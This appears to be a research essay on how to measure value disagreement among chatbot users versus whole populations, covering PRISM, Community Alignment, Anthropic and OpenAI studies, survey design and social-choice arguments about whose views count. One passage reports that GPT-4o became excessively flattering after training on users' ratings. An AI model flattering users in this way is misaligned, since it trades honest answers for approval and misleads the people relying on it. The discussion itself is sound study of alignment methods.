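| Anthropic, Public Record | YouGov's online panel, 2025 | US | 51,993 | Answer questions about AI and their use of it |

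Only the interviews recruited from the users of a particular product. The other four studies asked wider groups of people about chatbots or what chatbots write. Many of those people use chatbots, but they aren't a sample of chatbot users.

In PRISM, 16% of participants had never knowingly used a language model and only 7% reported using one every day. In 2026, about half of American chatbot users used one daily. PRISM records each participant's use, so a researcher can drop the non-users. The remaining participants are still English speakers who do paid tasks online, and they rated models from 2023.

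YouGov matched Meta's sample to each country's population on characteristics such as age, education and region. The sample therefore represents adults in countries such as India and Italy, presumably including many who have never used a chatbot. For Community Alignment, annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons. The researchers balanced the annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, which makes the data more diverse but no closer to the make-up of any chatbot's users.

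Anthropic invited every account holder over one week in December, so the participants were all users. They also chose to take part, and Anthropic cautions that they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. About 29% of participants were in North America. A few months earlier, the United States had accounted for 21.6% of Claude use and Canada for far less, so North Americans were probably somewhat overrepresented.

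### What the studies found about disagreement

Participants in PRISM mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. They also preferred different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. The most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others.

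People who ask for the same thing may mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed the short instructions that PRISM's participants had written for an ideal model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of participants mentioned any other value. But some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few wanted the model to give unpopular views. Some participants asked for a human-like chatbot or strict limits on its answers, while others asked for the opposite. The percentages are approximate, because two people who independently coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

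A study of ratings can also miss disagreement if the replies users rate are too similar. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group of users would like the reply to draw on their faith, and another would prefer a secular reply. If both replies shown are secular, the ratings can't reveal this difference.

To avoid the problem, the researchers gave their 15,000 participants answers chosen to differ in values. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression over security, which covered only 41% of people's preferences. Sets of four answers generated in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values, as Community Alignment does,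 raised this to 60%. Older data sets of ratings, including PRISM, probably understate how much people disagree.

OpenAI reports that its participants' rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model instructed to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. This measures agreement with OpenAI's rules, and participants could still disagree widely with one another. The average would be the same if everyone agreed with the rules on 80% of prompts, or if 80% of people agreed on every prompt and the other 20% on none. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI left disagreement among participants to future research but released the data, so other researchers can examine it.

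The Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed also wanted different things. The most common wish, to do better and more meaningful work, was the main one for only 19% of them. While 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted, 10.8% worried that it is too permissive or agreeable. Anthropic found that people tended to have both hopes and fears rather than being either optimists or pessimists. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about depending on it.

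The interviewer asked about people's hopes first and then about developments that would go against them, which may have encouraged people to mention both sides. Anthropic acknowledges this but argues that question order can't explain why the pattern was much stronger for some topics than for others. Claude conducted the interviews and also sorted the answers into categories, so the percentages depend partly on its judgement.

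Anthropic's Public Record gives the best comparison between users and everyone else, because the same people answered questions about their AI use and their opinions. It identified 2,717 people who use AI every day both at work and in private life, about 6% of Americans aged 16 and over. They were less worried than the public about every harm the survey listed, more trusting of AI companies and less inclined to slow AI development. But 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public. The margin of error for the heavy users is at least 1.9 points, so the two groups are hard to tell apart on that question.

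Heavy users like AI more than other people do but don't oppose regulating it, so a developer who knew only that they like AI could misjudge their views on regulation. The published results cover only AI, not religion, family or other political questions. YouGov also filled quotas from its online panel instead of selecting people at random, so the sample may contain too many people who spend a lot of time online.

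### Ratings and conversations inside the product

Companies already collect users' opinions through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to a chatbot's answers. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that common problems included hard-to-find forms and unclear terms. They still see user feedback as cheap, easy to collect at scale and potentially more representative than feedback from trained annotators.

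Whether ratings of a chatbot's answers represent its users depends on who leaves them. Suppose 10 of every 100 users each send 100 messages a week and rate 2% of the answers, while the other 90 each send five messages and rate 1%. The heavy users leave 20 ratings and the others leave 4.5, so a tenth of the users supply 82% of the ratings. The company could correct for this by counting each account once, but it would still know nothing about the people who never rate an answer.

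Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a poor measure of disagreement, because users rate answers to different questions. In PRISM, Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly in ordinary ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Two groups with identical values could therefore rate the same chatbot differently because they use it for different things.

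A rating also isn't necessarily a considered judgement. As Frik and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Users presumably rewarded answers that pleased them at the time, though many of them might say in a survey that they don't want a chatbot to flatter them.

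A company could instead infer its users' values from what they type, without requiring anyone to click a button. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with 20 people who each chatted with an AI companion for a month, exchanging about 159 messages on average. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a questionnaire covering 19 values. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well overall, but overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

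If the same error occurred across a whole user base, users would look less traditional than they are. A researcher who compared these estimates with a national survey could find a gap between users and the public that was entirely due to the method. Twenty people are too few to show how large the error would be. They were also chatting about their daily lives. Someone who uses a chatbot only to fix spreadsheets reveals very little about religion or family, so a company can infer the most about users who confide in its product.

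Studying users' conversations also raises a problem of consent. The people Anthropic interviewed knew they were taking part in research and that the company might publish what they wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a divorce hasn't agreed to join a study of family values. Deleting names offers limited protection, because language models can infer sensitive characteristics from ordinary text, according to research that Yun and colleagues cite. If a company asks permission first, it will study only the users who agree.

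Chatbots can also change the opinions researchers are trying to measure. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six language models. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On American political issues, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot may therefore have influenced an opinion inferred from the end of a conversation, so researchers should ask survey participants about their values before having them try a model.

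### Are the ratings stable preferences?

All of these methods assume that people have opinions to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used to train models don't reflect stable preferences. Some people have no opinion but answer because they were asked. Others form an opinion on the spot, and would form a different one if the question were worded differently. People may also understand a word such as "helpful" differently, so that they appear to disagree about an answer when they are judging different qualities.

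To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated very similar material more than once. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team concluded that 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material reflected no real opinion, but these were often ratings of trivial exchanges such as the greeting. When the material involved values, the researchers mostly judged that people had formed an opinion on the spot, which still gives some information about what they care about.

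The second data set, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100, and rated an equivalent request in different words 0. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. Random errors would tend to cancel out, but the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half.

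This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weaker evidence that the consistent raters are right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who tries to distinguish degrees of harm has many more chances to contradict themselves. This could partly explain why consistent raters gave higher harm scores. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing one would move the average by only about 6.6 points.

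Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that inconsistent people were not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistency remained among people who had passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and type of content. Another is that statistical models of noisy ratings can already handle the problem. They answer that such models don't distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording, and that these cases need different remedies. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better-trained models.

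The objection also applies to general-population surveys, so going back to Pew or the World Values Survey doesn't avoid it. It comes from research on public opinion, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time.

Unstable answers matter especially for measuring polarisation, because they make a population look more divided than it is. If the instability is random,

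measured variance = variance of stable opinions + variance of the noise

Asking the same people twice makes it possible to separate noise from stable opinions. If their opinions haven't changed in the meantime, the variance of the noise is half the average squared difference between a person's two answers, because the difference includes noise from both. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale have a variance of 10, and the average squared difference is 6. Noise then accounts for 3 of the 10, and stable opinions for 7.

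Chatbot users seem to follow politics more closely than other people, so their answers to political questions may be more stable. If random variation in answers added 1 point of variance among users and 3 among all adults, users would look less divided even if their stable opinions varied just as much. Researchers can't detect this if they ask each question only once.

Another remedy is to give people time to form an opinion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses the subject in small groups and then answers again. Meta held one in 2023, where 393 Americans discussed matters such as how human-like chatbots should be. Hewitt and colleagues used it and three other polls as a benchmark for their own experiment. In the four polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 on average. In the experiment, it rose by about 0.1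 after people talked with a language model, which was not significantly more than among people who had chatted about travel. Users' first reactions and their considered opinions can show different amounts of disagreement, so a developer has to decide which it wants to measure.

### A workable combined design

A better study would combine a short survey of randomly selected adults with the usage totals that companies already publish. Participants would first report which chatbots they use, how often and in what language, and whether they have a personal or a work account. They would then answer about ten questions on values, copied word for word from Pew or the World Values Survey, with "don't know" as an option. Two weeks later, some would answer a few of the questions again, to show how stable the answers are.

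This would give the full distribution of opinion among users and non-users in the same country at the same time. The usage totals would show each age group's share of messages, which people can't report accurately, so a researcher could estimate opinion per message as well as per person. The researcher would need only the totals, so nobody would have to link an individual's answers to their account.

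The developer could ask a random sample of its account holders the same value questions in every country where it operates. These users would choose whether to answer, as in the Claude interviews. But in countries that also have the random survey, researchers could compare their answers with those of the users in that survey. Similar answers would be some reason to trust the account holders' answers in countries without the survey, and the size of any difference would give a rough idea of the error there. Anthropic has already run something like both surveys, the Public Record and a separate survey of about 9,700 randomly invited Claude users, but neither asked this set of value questions.

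The main difficulty with asking users directly is finding enough of them. About half of American adults use a chatbot, so a survey would need about 2,000 adults to reach 1,000 users. It would need about 16,700 adults to reach 1,000 Claude users. In a country where 10% of adults use chatbots, it would need 10,000 adults to reach 1,000 users of any chatbot.

Screening makes this cheaper. All 16,700 adults would answer the questions about use, but only the 1,000 Claude users and 1,000 other people would go on to the value questions. If, hypothetically, screening costs $3 per person and the value questions cost another $15, the total would be about $80,000, compared with $300,000 for asking everyone both sets of questions. A panel that already records chatbot use, such as Pew's, would need little or no screening.

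By comparison, PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. At that rate, 1,500 people would cost about £16,000 if all of them finished, before any fees. A random sample costs more per person than volunteers do, and the developer would have to pay for translation and fieldwork again in each country. The developer could start with the countries that have the most users and report what share of its users live elsewhere.

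For outsiders to check the results, the developer would have to disclose:

- how many people used the product in the period, by country, language and age together
- how it counts a user, and whether the totals leave out work accounts, minors or people who refuse to share their data
- how many account holders it invited, how many answered, and how their use compares with that of everyone invited
- the exact questions in every language, and how consistently people answered them the second time
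- the full distribution of answers for users and non-users, with the weights
- who designed, paid for and analysed the survey, and what the company changed as a result.

Most of this is easy to publish once the survey exists. The first item may be the hardest to obtain, since a detailed table of users by country and age would be useful to competitors. A company could give the table to an outside survey organisation under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the weighted results, but readers would have to trust that organisation's calculations.

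## Whose disagreement should count: users, citizens or everyone affected?

Even a perfect survey of a chatbot's users wouldn't show whether theirs is the disagreement the chatbot should reflect. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "standing" for the question of whose values a system should take into account, and separates it from measurement (how to find out each person's values) and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that developers can't leave standing for the AI to work out, because any procedure for deciding who counts must start by counting somebody. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

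Leaving out even a few people can change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an option two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. If the developer counts only chatbot users, and the two people in the last row aren't users, B wins with 22 points to C's 21.

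This matters for chatbots because the usual method of training on human feedback works much like a Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, this method ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. The paper's formulas start from a "target population" of annotators but don't specify who should belong to it.

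### Users

The best argument for counting only users is that they receive the answers. If a chatbot is too blunt or gives advice that clashes with a user's religion, that user is the person most affected.

Few writers defend this position outright. Halpern and colleagues come close to assuming it when they say a trained model must generalise from its annotators to "a broader population of users". Baum cites a 2017 paper by Martin that considers three groups who might set an AI's ethics: its users, its designers and society as a whole.

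Democratic theory offers some support for counting only users. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule under which a person's voting weight on a decision grows with how much it affects her interests. If a decision affects only users, this rule gives everyone else a weight of zero. But the rule doesn't justify weighting users by how many messages they send, because a programmer who sends a hundred messages a day about code may have less at stake than someone who asks once whether to leave her husband.

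Weighting opinions by chatbot use also favours rich countries. If Claude's users set the weights, a working-age adult in Singapore would count about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria, going by Anthropic's 2025 usage index. Nigerians could reasonably object that their opinions shouldn't count for less just because fewer of them can afford a subscription.

Another objection is that users may want things that harm other people. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Driving faster saves them time but causes more pollution for everyone else. He cites Mersky and Samaras's finding that such a car's programming can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13%, which would add up to a large amount across all the world's cars.

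Baum also mentions Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it and soon began producing obscenities. Tay shows the risk of learning from whoever chooses to take part, but it is a weak argument against user weights in general, because a few pranksters would find it much harder to skew a random sample of users.

### Citizens

The case for counting all citizens starts from their equal standing. People who never read a newspaper still get a full vote, and arguably the opinions of people who never use a chatbot should count fully too. If half of a country's adults use chatbots, the answers they get may influence elections and public debate, and the results also affect the other half.

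The traditional view behind this argument is that authority governs a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Fung and Gray attribute this presumption to many theories of democracy, though they explore an alternative. Those theories are about governments, so applying them to a company's product requires the further claim that a widely used chatbot resembles a public institution. That claim is more plausible when the chatbot answers political questions than when it gives recipes.

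Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, give a different reason for looking beyond individual users. They argue that what counts as appropriate behaviour often depends on shared expectations. Someone who asks how much money to give his parents is partly asking what his family and neighbours would expect, and a survey of chatbot users may describe those expectations poorly. The paper's preferred unit is the cultural community, identified by language, family background and self-described identity as well as nationality. It adds that knowledge about a community shouldn't override values a user has expressed.

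Re3Culture is a data set collected from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed from each other about as much as whole cultures did. A national average can therefore misrepresent the values of a chatbot's users if they come mainly from some of those groups.

Citizen weights may serve users badly for the same reason. In the United States, slightly more than half of the weight would go to people who never use a chatbot. People aged 65 and over would get about twice as much weight as their share of users. If they preferred longer, more formal answers, for instance, the chatbot would write too formally for most of its users.

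It is also unclear which country's citizens should count. A question in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries, and a company that averaged their citizens' opinions would not match any one country. If it used each person's location instead, many immigrants would get answers that reflect the opinions of a citizenry they don't belong to.

### Everyone affected

The *all-affected principle* holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. He notes that the principle often conflicts with the standard view of who belongs in a democracy, since a decision can harm noncitizens and barely affect many citizens.

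Conitzer and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. Ideally, in their view, developers would consider the preferences of everyone a system will affect, its "stakeholder population". Since developers can't ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Other people would have to speak for small children and animals. Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to make systems fairer, catch more factual errors and win broader acceptance.

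It is difficult to work out who is affected. Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot may write insulting jokes about private individuals. Forbidding them would mainly affect the users who wanted the jokes, but if the company allows them, anyone could become a target. The affected group therefore depends on the outcome, which itself depends on who takes part in the decision.

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, sees this problem and argues that the principle should include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. For many decisions, that is nearly everyone in the world. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that in an ideal world anyone could vote, but argues that there should still be limits on what they can vote on.

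No survey covers everyone in the world. Surveys of adults leave out children under 15, who make up about a quarter of the population according to Baum. Future generations can't answer, so including them would mean choosing someone to guess their views.

Giving everyone a say also doesn't settle how much weight each person should have. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca that would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Suppose half of a country's adults use a chatbot, and every adult gets ten points to divide between its tone and its rules on harm to other people. If each user gives six points to tone and four to harm, while each non-user gives all ten to harm, users alone decide the tone but have only 29% of the weight on harm (4 of every 14 points). The proposal would let people concentrate their votes on what matters to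 them without a researcher having to measure how affected they are. But a survey would have to ask about priorities as well as opinions, and the surveys that alignment researchers use don't do this.

All three positions borrow from theories about voting, but being counted in a survey gives people much less power than a vote does. A company can include Nigerians in its reference population and still ignore them when it writes its rules. Someone who thinks people have a right to influence decisions that affect them may want elected representatives or regulation, and no set of survey weights would satisfy them.

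### People who stay away

Another objection to user weights is that they are circular. If people avoid a chatbot because its answers don't suit them, a survey of users will miss them. A developer who matches the chatbot to its users then preserves the answers that drove the others away, and the next survey makes the chatbot look well aligned.

The strength of this objection depends on how much a chatbot's answers affect whether people use it. Suppose a population is evenly split between two views, and 60% of a chatbot's answers fit the first view and 40% the second. After each round, the developer surveys the users and resets the chatbot to match their views. The table shows the share of answers that fit the first view under three invented assumptions about how many people on each side use the chatbot.

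| Share of each side that uses the chatbot | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, plus 0.4 times the share of answers that fit them | 60% | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| Proportional to the share of answers that fit them | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Proportional to the square of that share | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

In the first row, most people use the chatbot for reasons unrelated to its views. Usage is 54% on one side and 46% on the other, so matching the chatbot to its users brings it closer to the population. In the second row, the original bias persists, yet every survey of users shows a perfect match. In the third, people are quicker to leave a chatbot that doesn't suit them, and one side almost disappears from the user base.

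A company also influences who its users are through its prices, the languages it supports and the countries where it operates. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI system that follows a society's values by changing who makes up that society. A developer might do this unintentionally by marketing a product to programmers and then asking its users what they want.

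American evidence suggests that most people who don't use chatbots have other reasons. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users about five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the accuracy of the information | 45% | 76% |
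| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

A retired farmer who sees no use for a chatbot probably won't start using one just because its answers about immigration have changed. To the extent that non-users are like him, the first row of the earlier table is the most realistic.

But this reply to the objection is incomplete. Pew didn't offer a clash of values or culture as a reason, so the survey can't show how many people would have chosen it. Non-users gave about three of the five reasons on average, so those who cited a lack of interest may have had other motives too. Their lack of interest may also come from an impression that chatbots are made for other people, and distrust of a chatbot's accuracy could include a suspicion of political bias. The results also come from one country. The early study behind GlobalOpinionQA found that a model's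 answers were closer to American opinion than to that of most other countries, so a mismatch in values may keep more people away elsewhere.

In an open-ended question, Yao and colleagues asked people in their four Asian countries why they rarely used language models for matters such as personal advice, relationships or ethics. The reasons people gave included a mismatch of culture or values, unreliability or bias, and the model's lack of personal context. More than 80% thought it at least "somewhat necessary" to align models with their culture, and most said that better alignment would make them more willing to use models for such matters.

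This sample can't show how many people avoid chatbots altogether, because participants had to be at least "somewhat familiar" with language models and local companies recruited them as paid annotators for a project on cultural values. The text doesn't give the share of people who named each reason. Yao and colleagues pooled the four countries' answers, and if all 924 participants completed the questionnaire, 37% of the answers came from Singapore, by far the smallest country, and 23% from China. The 80% is also less impressive because three of the four possible answers about cultural alignment called it necessary to some degree.

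The two surveys are compatible, because one asked people who never use chatbots and the other asked people who avoid certain uses. A person may use a chatbot for spreadsheets but never ask it about their marriage. They count as a user, but a developer who looks only at conversations about family life will miss them. Circularity may therefore be a bigger problem for weights based on conversations about values than for weights that count every user once.

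A developer could test this by randomly assigning new users to different versions of a chatbot and tracking who keeps using each version and for what. If religious people stayed much longer with a version that took religion more seriously, the current user base would be a poor guide to what potential users want.

### Different decisions, different populations

A developer can choose different populations for different decisions about a chatbot's behavior, and the best choice for each decision depends largely on who bears the consequences.

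| Decision | Suggested reference population |
|---|---|
| Tone, length and other defaults | Users, and people who might become users |
| Contested political questions | All adults in the country concerned |
| Rules on harm to third parties | Everyone who could be harmed, with some protections that no majority can remove |

User weights make most sense for tone and defaults, because a non-user loses nothing if a chatbot is chatty. Including potential users reduces the circularity problem. For example, a developer could survey non-users who think they may start using a chatbot within a year and ask what they would want from it.

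For contested political questions, the people who live under a policy have a stronger claim to be counted than the people who ask a chatbot about it. Suppose 20% of a country's adults hold some view on pensions, but only 5% of the chatbot's users do. A chatbot that presents every view with at least 10% support would omit this one if it measured support among its users. Users would then hear less about a view that many of their fellow voters hold, and few people who hold it would be there to object. A general-population survey is the correct target here, and reweighting it to match users would introduce an error. The same is true when someone asks what French people think about pensions, because that question is about the French population.

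The survey still needs the right questions. Yao and colleagues tested whether people's answers to a general values questionnaire predicted which values they put first in specific situations. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used a language model to match the values in the two sets of answers, which may have added errors. Even so, the result is a good reason to ask people about pensions directly instead of inferring their opinions from how much they value tradition.

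The case against counting only users is clearest for rules on harm to third parties. Suppose 70% of users and 30% of non-users want a chatbot to make joke images of real people without their consent. If 49% of adults use chatbots, as Pew found, adults as a whole are almost evenly divided. A survey of adults is therefore a better starting point than a survey of users, though it still omits children and people abroad, who could also appear in such images. In line with Goodin's limits on what people can vote on, a company could also let public opinion decide how cautious the chatbot should be about satire, but forbid sexual images of real people whatever the survey finds.

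Many questions don't fit neatly into one row. Whether to move an elderly parent into a care home is a private decision, but it also involves shared expectations and the parent's own interests. People's priorities seem to vary by subject too. In Yao and colleagues' data, conformity ranked above self-direction on law and social justice but far below it on personal life choices. This fits the idea that shared norms should count for more on some subjects than on others, though it doesn't show how to divide the subjects. Baum's argument implies that the developer has to decide that before any survey begins, so the developer should publish which population it used for each kind of question and why.
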